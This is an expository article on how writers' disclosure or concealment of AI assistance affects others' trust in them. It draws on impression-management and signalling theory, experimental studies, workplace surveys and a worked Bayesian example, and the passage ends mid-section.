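# Impression management and the reputational effects of disclosing AI use

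## What counts as disclosing AI use, and what trust in a writer means

An AI disclosure is a statement from an author or publisher, presented to readers with the work, that AI helped produce it. It may be a line at the foot of an article, a sentence in a cover letter or a label on a post. Readers often think less of a writer when they learn that AI helped, but they may think better of one who volunteers the fact. Researchers who study this draw on theories of impression management (people's attempts to control how others see them) and signalling (how an observable act can inform others about a trait they cannot see).

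### A consultant and her client

A hypothetical consultant owes a client a report on whether to close one of his two warehouses. She did the interviews and built the cost model herself. She then had a chatbot draft about half the chapters from her notes, and she corrected and partly rewrote them. The contract has no clause on AI. Before she sends the report, she has to decide whether to mention the chatbot and, if so, what to say about it.

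| Situation | What the consultant says | What the client knows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | That a chatbot drafted parts of the report | AI helped, and she told him |
| Silence | Nothing about AI | Nothing for certain, though he may guess |
| Denial | That she used no AI | Only her word |
| Exposure | Nothing, or a denial, until the use comes out some other way | AI helped, and she did not tell him |

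She can disclose her AI use, stay silent about it or deny it. Exposure is outside her control and can follow either silence or denial, as when a colleague lets something slip or the client looks up a reference that does not exist. It is worse after a denial, because the client then learns that she lied rather than that she left something out.

Whether disclosure raises trust therefore depends on the alternative. If the client would never have found out, disclosure gives him a reason for doubt that he might never have had. If the writer would have been exposed, the client learns about the chatbot either way, and the difference is who tells him. If the alternative is denial, much depends on whether the denial is true, which the client usually cannot check.

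*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment that compares three of the four situations. Carnevale and two colleagues asked participants to evaluate an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In one version, the employee openly used AI for creative work. In another, the employee used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. Other participants read that the employee avoided AI because creativity should come from one's own thoughts, or read nothing about AI at all. Disclosure harmed the employee's reputation, and denial earned no better ratings than silence. But no version showed the employee being found out, so the result favours silence only if the AI use stays hidden, which the consultant can't guarantee.

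In a real case like hers, it did not hold. The trade site CMOtech reports that in October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of a $440,000 fee to the Australian government. Its report on compliance frameworks contained fabricated academic citations and a quotation wrongly attributed to a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged using ChatGPT in early drafting, but maintained that human reviewers had refined the text and that the findings stood. Deloitte had both kept quiet about using AI and supplied bad references, so we can't tell from this case how much harm each did. A client who found invented sources would still have been angry if the firm had disclosed its use of AI on page one.

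### Where AI use begins

The consultant clearly used AI, since a chatbot wrote sentences that reached the client. Many other cases are less clear. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli tried to list everything she had done with AI while writing her column. She had used Google's AI search summary and then its Gemini chatbot to check something she half remembered, and dropped the claim when Gemini couldn't provide a source. She pays attention to most of the squiggly lines Google Docs puts under possible errors. Autocomplete once supplied the spelling of "chagrin". She uses ChatGPT as a thesaurus, but has never asked an AI product to generate a column.

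Most readers would probably not count a spellchecker as AI use. But a disclosure that doesn't say how much AI helped leaves readers to guess, and if Navaroli had written only "I used AI for this column", many would have imagined much more than a spellchecker and a thesaurus. The amount of help also matters for the writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites work by Dhillon and colleagues in which sentence-level suggestions from an AI did not improve the quality of a text. Paragraph-level suggestions did, but writers felt less ownership of the result.

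### How many people use AI to write, and how many hide it

In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs, according to Gallup surveys reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026). Of those users, 51% used it for writing and editing, which is a little over a quarter of the workforce. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts daily use at 16% of employees in August, though 24% in professional services, the consultant's field.

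*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that by the end of December 2025, almost 90% of papers in PMC, a large archive of biomedical research, showed signs that a language model had helped to write or edit them. The estimate is based on the papers' wording, so it does not depend on authors disclosing AI use.

Figures on concealment do depend on it, and they vary a lot:

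- Deloitte's survey of British workers found that 63% had used generative AI for work and that 31% used it without their employer's knowledge, as Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports.
- In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 57% worldwide had avoided revealing their use of AI or had not been transparent about it, according to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*. The study covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, as Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) records.
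- One third of more than 1,500 British workers did not tell bosses or senior colleagues, and just 13% discussed their use openly with senior staff, in a poll that HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* describes.

Much of the difference between the polls comes from how their questions were worded. "Not transparent" includes people who never raised the subject, while "without my employer's knowledge" is narrower. In the last poll, about half of the respondents neither hid their AI use nor disclosed it. The motives are clearer. The same share of Deloitte's 25,000 respondents, 63%, worried that their manager might think AI could do their job, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). In the smaller poll, about a quarter expected co-workers to question their ability if they admitted to using AI.

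However, these surveys mostly concern disclosure to bosses and colleagues rather than to readers. The consultant's firm may have bought her the chatbot subscription and urged her to use it, while the client may still know nothing about it. The percentages are therefore at best a rough guide to how often writers don't tell their readers that they used AI.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Organisational researchers commonly use the definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The client is vulnerable in this way because he may close a warehouse on the consultant's advice and cannot redo her interviews. The paper distinguishes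 trust from cooperation, because the client could work well with the consultant while trusting her very little if he paid an auditor to check every figure. It also distinguishes trust from predictability, because a person who reliably looks after only himself is predictable too.

Trustworthiness is what the truster sees in the other person, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into three parts. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, so two clients may respond differently to the same cover letter.

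Now suppose the consultant discloses her AI use. The client had taken the report as evidence of her skill, so his estimate of her ability may drop when he learns that AI did some of the work. Because ability is specific to a domain, he might think less of her writing but not of her cost model, unless he begins to wonder about the cost model too. At the same time, she has told him something unflattering that she could have kept to herself. Her words match her conduct, which is one of the things people infer integrity from. The honesty gain is the rise in perceived honesty that comes from the admission alone, apart from what she admitted.

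Disclosure can also lower the client's view of her integrity, because integrity requires principles he finds acceptable, and he may think it unfair to charge a full fee for chapters that a chatbot drafted. He would then rate her integrity lower for the practice and higher for admitting it. (Whether people regard AI drafting as proper and normal in a given setting is called its legitimacy.) He may also feel that she could have taken more trouble over his report, which would lower his view of her benevolence. His overall trust depends on how he weighs these judgements. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have learned much about each other's goodwill. If so, a new client should give more weight to candour than an old one does. But a new client also has less evidence of her ability to set against the admission, so it is hard to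 say whether he would react better or worse than an old one.

### Trust in the text, the author and the institution

The client can believe the report but doubt the consultant, or the reverse. Strictly, the 1995 definition of trust applies only to a party that the truster believes acts by choice, so "trust in a text" is shorthand for a willingness to rely on its contents.

In experiments, readers' trust in a writer can differ from their willingness to use the writer's information. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed each of 547 participants a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. Participants then learned that JT had written it without AI, had written it with the help of a tool such as ChatGPT, or had let the tool write all of it. They rated JT's trustworthiness and said how likely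 they were to use the information to form their own opinion. Across both media, participants rated JT as significantly less trustworthy when AI had assisted than when it had not, but they were not significantly less willing to use the information. The study measured willingness with one question and trustworthiness with five, so it could have missed a small fall in willingness. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a reader can judge an argument for remote work on its merits even if AI helped to write it.

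A writer's AI use can also affect trust in the institution behind the work. In the Australian case, the firm paid the refund, and some suggested that future government contracts might carry stricter terms on AI. Those terms would also bind firms that had nothing to do with the report. Newspapers and universities are in a similar position, because many readers do not know the author's name and place whatever trust they have in the institution.

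### How experiments measure trust

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short invented scenarios like the one about JT. Researchers assign participants to versions at random, so a difference in the average ratings must come from whatever differs between the versions (or from chance). It pays to look closely at what does differ. Sahebi and colleagues obtained these average ratings of JT's trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 7:

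| | No AI | AI assisted | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

For the work email, the closest case here to the consultant's report, the difference between no AI and AI assistance is too small to distinguish from chance. Three features of the design limit the conclusions one can draw from this. Participants rated whether JT seemed dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy, but did not rate ability, where theory predicts the clearest loss. The comparison group read that JT had used no AI assistance, rather than reading nothing about AI. Finally, the information about AI came from the researchers and not from JT, so participants had no admission to reward. The results therefore reflect how people react to knowing about AI use, which is only part of how they react to a writer who discloses it.

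Participants also have to notice and understand the label. After reading, 4% of the no-AI group misidentified who had written the message, compared with 18% of the assisted group and 22% of the AI-alone group. The researchers excluded these people from the analysis, then reran it with everyone included and got the same findings.

Many studies hold the work constant and change only the label. In another of Carnevale's experiments, everyone heard the same short piece of music. Some believed that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed that a first-year music student had. Some in each group were also told that the work came from a "collaboration with AI technology". This disclosure hurt both composers' reputations, although listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less. Since the music never varied, its quality cannot explain the drop. But this design leaves out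 how AI changes the work in ordinary life, for better or worse, where a client reads the disclosure together with the prose that the chatbot helped to write. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* did vary the writing, and its pre-registered test found no effect.

Rating scales are cheap, and with the right items they can separate ability from integrity. But trust under the 1995 definition involves risk, and participants risk nothing by circling a number. Scales therefore capture perceived trustworthiness better than trust. Asking people what they would do with the information comes a little closer to measuring trust, though it still records an intention. Behavioural measures record a choice with consequences, such as how much of their own money participants hand to a partner who is free to keep it, or whether a customer pays for a second report.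 These measures are rarer, partly because they cost more to run, and many still involve strangers who meet once.

A reputation grows out of repeated dealings. The client has perhaps read four earlier reports by the consultant, he can ask her which chapters the chatbot drafted, and in a year he will know whether closing the warehouse was a good idea. A vignette measures the first reaction of someone who has none of this. It can show that a label lowers ratings, and it is a fair way to compare labels, but it cannot show whether the drop fades by the third disclosure or whether the client ever stops hiring the consultant. Using Zimmer's name adds a real reputation, but no listener had ever depended on him for anything.

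This limitation may affect one effect of an admission more than the other. Doubts about ability can arise as soon as the client reads the cover letter, so a vignette study will detect them. Integrity depends partly on whether a person's past actions are consistent, which a client cannot judge from one encounter, so one-off experiments may well understate what a writer gains from being candid every time.

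## How impression-management theory explains disclosure

A consultant who mentions in her cover letter that she used a chatbot is choosing how much of her working method the client sees. Sociologists and psychologists were studying such choices decades before chatbots existed. Their theories help predict who will disclose AI use and how an audience will react.

### Front stage and backstage

Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, analysed ordinary social life as if it were theatre. The front region is where someone performs for an audience. The back region, or backstage, is where the performer routinely and knowingly contradicts that performance. A watch repairer asks the customer to leave the watch and come back later, so the customer sees a working watch but not how much work it needed or how many mistakes the repairer made. In another of Goffman's examples, a factory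 worker who wants to look busy all day needs somewhere to hide the jig that lets him do a day's work with less than a day's effort.

Goffman observed that people who present a product tend to show only the finished thing, and that if it took very little effort, they conceal this too. A consultant who doesn't mention using a chatbot fits this pattern. Goffman also thought that nearly every legitimate occupation involves some concealed practices. On this view, staying silent about AI use is ordinary, and disclosing it is unusual because it shows the audience something that normally stays backstage.

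However, a short disclosure reveals only one part of what happened backstage. Goffman describes hospital nurses who seem to be chatting with a patient while they watch his breathing and skin colour, so his family thinks little of them. He also notes that undertakers charge a lot for the coffin because customers can't see most of the other costs of a funeral. The consultant has the same problem. Her client can see the prose, but not the hours she spent on interviews or on correcting the chatbot's drafts. If he thinks of the prose as what he is paying for, telling him "I used AI" loses her credit for it without earning her any for the work he can't see.

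Goffman also distinguished the expressions a person gives from those a person gives off. People give expressions openly, mostly in words, to convey information. They give off expressions through everything else that others take as a sign of what they are really like. Because words are easy to control, audiences check them against these other signs. For example, a crofter's wife in Shetland would listen politely while a visitor praised her cooking and watch how fast he ate it.

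The sentence about the chatbot is an expression given. Its position in the letter and the writing in the report are expressions given off. A client who reads that AI provided "light editing help", and then finds half the chapters in a smooth style unlike the consultant's emails, will trust the style more than the sentence. The consultant could disguise the style, but Goffman expected the audience to keep the advantage in such contests. He was thinking of people in each other's presence, though, and a reader can't watch the consultant's face. He also used his evidence, a mixture of research, memoirs and his own fieldwork, to illustrate the framework rather than to test it.

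### Wanting an impression and making one

In *Impression Management*, Leary and Kowalski (1990) reviewed the psychological research and divided impression management into two components. Impression motivation is how much people want to control the way others see them. Impression construction is choosing an impression to make and how to convey it. Someone can be highly motivated to control how others see them without acting on that motivation.

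People are more motivated to manage an impression when it matters to their goals, such as when their behaviour is public, when they depend on the audience or when they expect to meet again. Motivation also increases with the value of what is at stake. In one study that Leary and Kowalski cite, people ingratiated themselves more with a job interviewer as competition for the job increased. Motivation also increases with the gap between the image people want and the one they think others have of them, for example after a public failure. A consultant who depends on one client, hopes for another contract and wrote a poor last report should therefore care a great deal about her cover letter.

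But this doesn't tell us whether she will disclose. Fear of losing the client could make her hide the chatbot, or make her own up before he finds out. Which she does depends on construction, and here Leary and Kowalski list five influences:

- **Self-concept.** Most people have absorbed a rule against lying and doubt that they could keep up a false image, so they usually stay close to how they see themselves. They stretch the truth further when exposure is unlikely.
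- **Desired and undesired identities.** A man who abhors bigots may bend over backwards to avoid any hint of bigotry. Likewise, a consultant who despises cheats might disclose even trivial help.
- **Role.** People expect a member of the clergy to have impeccable morals and a leader to seem competent. Clients expect expertise from a consultant, which gives her a reason to keep quiet.
- **The audience's values.** A client who uses chatbots all day is a safer person to tell than one who complains about them.
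- **Current or potential image.** If the client already thinks highly of her skill, she has more room to admit to help. If he already suspects AI, silence protects less.

### Looking principled and looking able

In a 1982 chapter, the psychologists Edward Jones and Thane Pittman classified self-presentation by the impression that people are trying to create. They were interested in behaviour "designed to elicit or shape others' attributions", in a phrase that Greenwald and Breckler quote in *To Whom Is the Self Presented?* (1985). An attribution here is a judgement about what someone is like. Jones and Pittman saw a motive of power in it, since a person who shapes these judgements can influence how others act. They described five tactics, each of which can backfire in its own way. The consultant could use any of them in her letter:

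| Tactic | Desired impression | What she might write | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Likeable | "I know how much you value openness, and I do too" | She seems to be flattering him |
| Self-promotion | Able | "I directed the chatbot and caught its mistakes" | She seems conceited |
| Exemplification | Morally worthy | "You have a right to know that a chatbot drafted half the chapters" | She seems sanctimonious or hypocritical |
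| Intimidation | Dangerous | "The contract allows AI, and I won't reopen the fee" | She seems to be bluffing |
| Supplication | In need of help | "I could never have met your deadline without a chatbot" | She seems lazy |

Voluntary disclosure is mainly exemplification. It presents the consultant as someone who tells clients what they would want to know, even when doing so may harm her. It also works against self-promotion, because disclosing AI use makes her seem less able even as it makes her seem more honest.

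She can instead stay silent about using AI, and so still appear able without explicitly claiming to be candid. If she falsely denies using it, she claims to be both able and honest, and she loses her reputation for both if she is found out.

She might try to get around the conflict by adding that she did all the interviews, built the cost model and checked every figure. If true, this gives the client a better picture of her work. But the more of the letter she devotes to her own merits, the less the admission looks like a sacrifice. The conflict also depends on what the client thinks AI help implies. If he hired her to advise him on using chatbots, saying that she used one well may make her look both candid and competent.

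### Who discloses, to whom and how vaguely

These theories were not written with AI in mind, and the predictions that follow are derivations from them and not findings.

Impression-management theory suggests that writers will disclose AI use more readily when their reputation rests on something other than writing. Goffman noted that professionals care most about the performance their occupational reputation comes from, and may be quite modest elsewhere. An engineer who admits that a chatbot wrote the covering memo for a bridge design loses much less reputation than a novelist who admits that one wrote a chapter. Some evidence is consistent with this. *What Shapes Writers’ Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which disclosure varied with the type of task and with the judgement that writers expected from readers.

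The theory also predicts that people will tell colleagues about their AI use before they tell clients. Goffman used "team" for the people who cooperate to keep up a performance, and teammates already share its secrets. A boss is harder to classify, as both a teammate in front of the client and an audience with power over pay. The surveys in which workers hid their AI use from employers fit this, although they don't show whether the same people told their peers. A consultant has more to lose by admitting anything unflattering to a regular client, because his business is worth more to her, but she will also find it harder to keep up a pretence with him year after year.

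A vaguely worded disclosure earns some of the credit for candour while doing less damage to the writer's perceived ability. "AI tools supported the preparation of this report" is true whether a chatbot fixed the commas or wrote half the chapters. Goffman quotes a description of the perfect reply to an awkward question in the House of Commons, which is brief, accurate in every word and apparently complete, but reveals nothing. Vagueness suits heavy users best, because a writer who had only a little help does better to say exactly how little. If readers realise this, they will start to take vague statements as a sign of heavy use, and vagueness will become less advantageous.

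### When the admission looks self-serving

An audience that knows people manage impressions will ask what a writer gains by admitting to AI use. A client has more reason to be cynical about a consultant's admission if her contract required it or if he was about to find out anyway. He may also be cynical if the admission comes with a request. For example, "A chatbot drafted parts of this, so please excuse any errors" shifts the blame for mistakes onto the software, even though the consultant is still paid for the work.

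The consultant may not notice how her admission sounds. Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides argue that people commonly mismanage the impressions they make without realising it, partly because they fail to take the other person's perspective. The admission feels brave to the consultant because she nearly said nothing, but the client never saw her hesitate and may see it as an excuse.

Exemplification also risks hypocrisy. Suppose she writes a paragraph about her commitment to transparency and discloses that a chatbot drafted some chapters, but not that it also suggested which warehouse to close. If the client learns this later, he will probably think worse of her than if she had never raised the subject. People generally approve of those who endorse moral norms, but they often judge someone who preaches honesty and then deceives more harshly than someone who deceives without preaching. This extra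 condemnation seems to be weaker in some cultures than in the United States. Goffman would add that one discreditable discovery casts doubt on areas where the person has nothing to hide, which here could include the interviews.

The risk in disclosing AI use comes more from claiming to be principled than from the information disclosed. A consultant who writes, "A chatbot drafted chapters 3 to 6 from my notes, and I revised them," makes no such claim and gives the client something he can check. A plain and complete disclosure should therefore be less open to a charge of hypocrisy than a warm and partial one, though it may also earn less praise at the time.

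### How expecting disclosure changes the work

Everything so far assumes that the writer finishes the work before deciding what to say about it. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow, Bauer and colleagues examined what happens when creators know from the start that the audience will learn about the AI. Building on Goffman, they proposed that such creators fear the audience will not recognise their contribution, and so collaborate with the AI differently. They ran two experiments, published in Information Systems Research, in which some people made images with a text-to-image tool and others judged them.

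In the first experiment, design students used AI to make two images on the theme "What is beauty?". They were to assume that viewers would be told about the AI only for the second image. When the AI use was hidden, Jussupow and colleagues counted 12 cases of students trying to keep the image realistic and 10 of students trying to avoid AI errors. With disclosure, these fell to one and zero, while attempts at something imaginative or surreal rose from three to 16. The students were trying to control what the first image might unintentionally reveal, and had less reason to do so with the second. But since the disclosed image always came second, practice or tiredness could explain some of the change.

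The second experiment removed this problem by assigning designers to conditions at random. The main analysis covered 118 designers, who used the image generator DALL-E to make "A Portrait of a Good Life". They learned in advance whether the judges would be told about the AI and whether the judges had made images with AI before. Designers who expected disclosure to inexperienced judges wrote prompts with 31.9% fewer words and reported 13.9% less effort, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity*. With experienced judges, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

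The designers also guessed what the judges would think, and their guesses help explain the result. Those who expected their AI use to be disclosed to inexperienced judges thought the judges would rate their effort about one point lower on a seven-point scale and estimate that the work took 44 fewer minutes. They did not expect significantly lower ratings for originality, appeal or quality. This suggests that they worried more about losing credit for the image than about the judges disliking it. In an Adobe survey of over 2,500 creative professionals that Carnevale cites, 69% said AI helped them express their creativity more effectively, so there may well be a gap between how creators see such work and how they expect others to see it.

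One of the designers' guesses bears directly on the honesty gain. Those who expected their AI use to be disclosed to inexperienced judges thought the judges would be less inclined to call the image "an honest work", by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that they expected disclosure to make them look less honest, though "honest work" can also mean honest toil. The guess also doesn't concern voluntary disclosure, because the researchers controlled the label.

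*The Indirect Disclosure Effect* concludes that most creators withdrew from the creative process when they expected disclosure. In the coding of prompts from designers facing inexperienced judges, 12 of the 23 who expected disclosure left the concept of the image largely to the AI, compared with 9 of the 24 who were promised secrecy. The gap was wider for leading strongly with their own ideas, which 1 of the 23 did, compared with 7 of the 24. Of another 27 designers who were told nothing about disclosure, 14 left the concept largely to the AI and 6 led strongly. This third group was therefore close to the disclosure group on the first measure, though closer to the secrecy group on the second. The groups are small, but some of the difference between disclosure and secrecy may come from people trying harder when they have AI use to hide.

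The judges could see the difference between the images. The next table shows how the ratings changed when the creator had expected disclosure and, separately, when the judges read that the designer had worked with AI. The second experiment's figures come from inexperienced judges.

| | Creator expected disclosure, experiment 1 | Creator expected disclosure, experiment 2 | Judges read about AI, experiment 1 | Judges read about AI, experiment 2 |
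|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (7-point scale) | +1.13 | +0.35 | −0.42 | −0.28 (not significant) |
| Appeal (7-point scale) | −0.47 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.83 |
| Quality (10-point scale) | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.30 | −0.92 | −0.95 |

People who expected their AI use to be disclosed made images that judges rated as more novel but less appealing, regardless of what the judges read about the images. Five expert judges rated the images made for experienced audiences and saw no significant difference, though five is a very small number of judges.

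In the last two columns, the comparison group read that a professional designer had used traditional software such as Photoshop. That was untrue, so these columns compare disclosure with a false denial rather than with silence. The denial seems to have fooled few people in the second experiment, where both groups later put AI's involvement at around 80%. Yet the judges who read about the AI still gave lower ratings for appeal and quality. In the first experiment, the penalty almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much effort people thought the creator had made. That fits the creators' fears, although people who like an image may also assume that it took more work.

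If the same thing happens with writing, a client who insists on an AI label when commissioning a report may lead the consultant to put less effort into it. Experiments that show everyone the same text can't detect this drop in effort. They also don't show that it occurs when a writer decides for herself, after finishing, to mention that she used a chatbot.

### Can a managed admission be sincere?

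Disclosure can be honest even when it is a form of impression management. Replying to two other psychologists who thought that impression-management models were really about pretence, Leary and Kowalski say that nothing in the theory requires a managed impression to be false. People often select true things about themselves to show, and sometimes they have to make a conscious effort to be seen accurately. The consultant who explains which chapters she wrote herself is doing this, even if she chooses her words with the client's opinion in mind. According to a reference article from EBSCO, realistic self-presentation is also likely to work better than pretence over time.

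Goffman gives the example of baseball umpires, whose code requires them to avoid both corrupt deals and innocent behaviour that might look like one. An honest umpire therefore has to manage appearances as carefully as a crooked one. But Goffman's view is less comforting than Leary and Kowalski's. He wrote that "as performers we are merchants of morality", concerned in that role with seeming to meet moral standards rather than with meeting them.

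Both can be right, because the client wants two things from the disclosure. He wants to know which chapters to check, and he can learn that from a true statement whatever her motive was. He would also like to know whether she will be honest next time, when honesty might hurt her more. The truth of the statement isn't enough to show that, so he has to consider whether a less honest consultant would have written the same letter.

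## When an admission is a credible signal of honesty

A dishonest consultant can type "A chatbot drafted chapters 3 to 6" as easily as an honest one can. A client can treat the admission as evidence of honesty only if dishonest consultants are less likely to make it. Economists have studied problems like this since the 1970s, mostly in relation to job applicants and sellers. One of their arguments explains when an act can reveal a hidden trait. Another implies that writers couldn't hide their AI use at all, because readers would infer it from their silence.

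### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who has to hire people before knowing how productive they are. Applicants can't change some of the facts the employer sees, such as their age, but they can change others, such as their education. Spence called the changeable ones signals. The cost of acquiring a signal can include time and mental strain as well as money.

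His critical assumption is that the signal is easier to send for people who have the hidden trait than for people who lack it. If it were equally easy for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't study if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* has to be above 1. The more productive ones will study if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* has to be below 2. Everyone would study if y* were below 1, and nobody would if it were above 2. A threshold of 1.5 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, although education makes nobody more productive in this example.

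Admitting to AI use lowers a consultant's reputation, but that loss alone doesn't meet Spence's condition, because a client who can't tell honest consultants from dishonest ones will mark both down by the same amount. The difference more likely comes from how uncomfortable the consultants feel about keeping quiet. Suppose silence causes an honest consultant 3 units of discomfort and a dishonest one only 1. If the admission lowers each one's reputation by 2 units overall, only the honest one will make it. If the loss is half a unit, both will, and if it is 4 units, neither will. As with education, the loss has to fall within a certain range for the signal to be credible.

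Follow-up questions may also be harder for a dishonest consultant. A client who hears that the consultant used a chatbot may ask how she checked its drafts, which is awkward to answer if she didn't.

### Why silence doesn't give writers away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a seller will reveal if he can keep quiet but can't lie. In his example, buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. The seller therefore does best by telling buyers everything, even though Grossman assumed that he would never deal with them again, which gives him the strongest reason to hide bad news.

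Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, a response Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

Economists call this process unravelling. *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient* (Celik, 2014) describes how it works. The seller with the best product reveals its quality. Buyers then know that silent sellers have something worse, so the seller with the second-best product gains by revealing too, and so on down to the worst.

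Suppose four consultants used AI for none, a quarter, half and all of their reports, and each could prove it. If clients prefer human writing, the consultant who used none would disclose first. The one who used it for a quarter would follow, then the one who used it for half, and clients would correctly assume that the silent one had used it for everything. These disclosures would tell clients how much each consultant used AI without helping them judge who was honest, because even a dishonest consultant would disclose to avoid a worse assumption.

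In practice, many writers stay silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists several obstacles to unravelling that earlier researchers identified, including doubt about whether the sender has any evidence, the cost of disclosure, and naive audiences. All three have counterparts in AI disclosure.

**Non-use is hard to prove.** Unravelling starts with the person who has the best news, here the consultant who used no AI. She can show her notes and early drafts, but she can't prove that she never opened a chatbot. If she says she didn't, a consultant who did can say the same. In a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye, some sellers have no information about their product and can't prove that they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with bad news "pool" with these uninformed sellers by keeping quiet.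 In the same way, AI users who keep quiet can pass for non-users who have no proof.

**Readers may not suspect anything.** Grossman's argument depends on buyers wondering why the seller hasn't told them the number of apples. A client who has never thought about chatbots won't wonder why the cover letter doesn't mention one, so the consultant loses nothing by staying silent.

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers who must pay to disclose their quality. Celik explains that sellers below some quality threshold then stay silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and disclosure costs 0.1. A seller at the threshold, t, earns the same by disclosing as by staying silent, so t − 0.1 = t/2 and t is 0.2. Silence then implies only that quality is below 0.2, not that it is the worst possible. The accounting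 researcher Robert Verrecchia found a similar threshold for company managers in 1983, as Zhu summarises in *Verrecchia (1983)*. The threshold rises with the cost of disclosure, according to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*.

In these models, the cost of disclosure is separate from the bad news itself. For the consultant, it might include the trouble of keeping records of what the chatbot wrote, or the risk that other clients hear about it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that such costs don't always prevent unravelling, for example when very bad outcomes are common enough that silence looks very bad. They also let the cost vary between senders in ways the audience can't see, which helps explain why the company earnings forecasts they studied contained so much bad news. A writer's conscience could work like one of these hidden costs, except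 that it makes disclosure easier.

Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent their products, but a writer can easily misrepresent her use of AI.

### A worked example

Readers can't tell from silence alone that a writer used AI, so AI users have a real choice about disclosure, and readers can learn something from what they choose. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 writers, half are honest and half are dishonest. Half of each type use AI, and 80% of the honest users and 20% of the dishonest users disclose it.

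| | Honest | Dishonest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI and disclosed it | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Used AI and stayed silent | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Used no AI and stayed silent | 250 | 250 | 500 |

A reader can apply Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, by counting only the writers who did what the reader observed. Of the 250 who disclosed AI use, 200 are honest, so disclosure raises the probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.8. Of the 750 who stayed silent, 300 are honest, so silence lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. A writer who discloses is certain to have used AI, while the probability for a silent writer is 250 out of 750, or one third.

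We can score the reader's trust in the writer as w times the probability that she is honest, minus L times the probability that she used AI. The weight w is how much the reader cares about honesty, and L is how much trust the writer loses if the reader is certain she used AI.

- Disclosure scores 0.8w − L.
- Silence scores 0.4w − L/3.

Disclosure is better if 0.4w is greater than two thirds of L, which means that L must be below 0.6w.

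But that assumes readers realize that a silent writer may have used AI. If they take silence to mean that the writer used no AI, they have no reason to lower their estimate of the writer's honesty from 0.5. Silence then scores 0.5w, so disclosure is better only if L is below 0.3w.

Finally, suppose a rule requires everyone to disclose and everyone obeys. All 500 AI users disclose, half of them are honest, and the probability of honesty stays at 0.5. The honesty gain is zero, because the admission no longer distinguishes between the two types. With w at 10 and L at 4, the scores are:

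| | Disclosure | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers allow for hidden AI use | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Readers take silence to mean no AI | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Everyone must disclose and obeys | 1.0 | 5.0 (non-users only) |

Admitting AI use therefore helps a writer when readers are suspicious and hurts her when they are trusting. Suspicion also lowers the scores of writers who used no AI, and so have nothing to admit, from 5 to 2.7.

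The example also shows why a disclosure penalty is hard to interpret. An experiment that compares disclosure with silence measures the loss from AI use minus any gain from honesty. A penalty near zero could mean that readers don't mind AI use, or that they mind it a lot but give the writer almost as much credit for admitting it.

### What stops dishonest writers from copying

The example assumes fixed disclosure rates, but they might change. When readers are suspicious, disclosure scores 4 and silence 2.7, so dishonest writers have a reason to start disclosing too. As more of them do, the admission becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

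To see where this ends, suppose that every honest AI user discloses, because she dislikes hiding it, and that dishonest users do whatever scores better. If L is less than w, more of them disclose until disclosure and silence score the same. This happens when the share of dishonest users who disclose is (w − L)/(w + L). If L is at least w, none of them disclose. With w still at 10:

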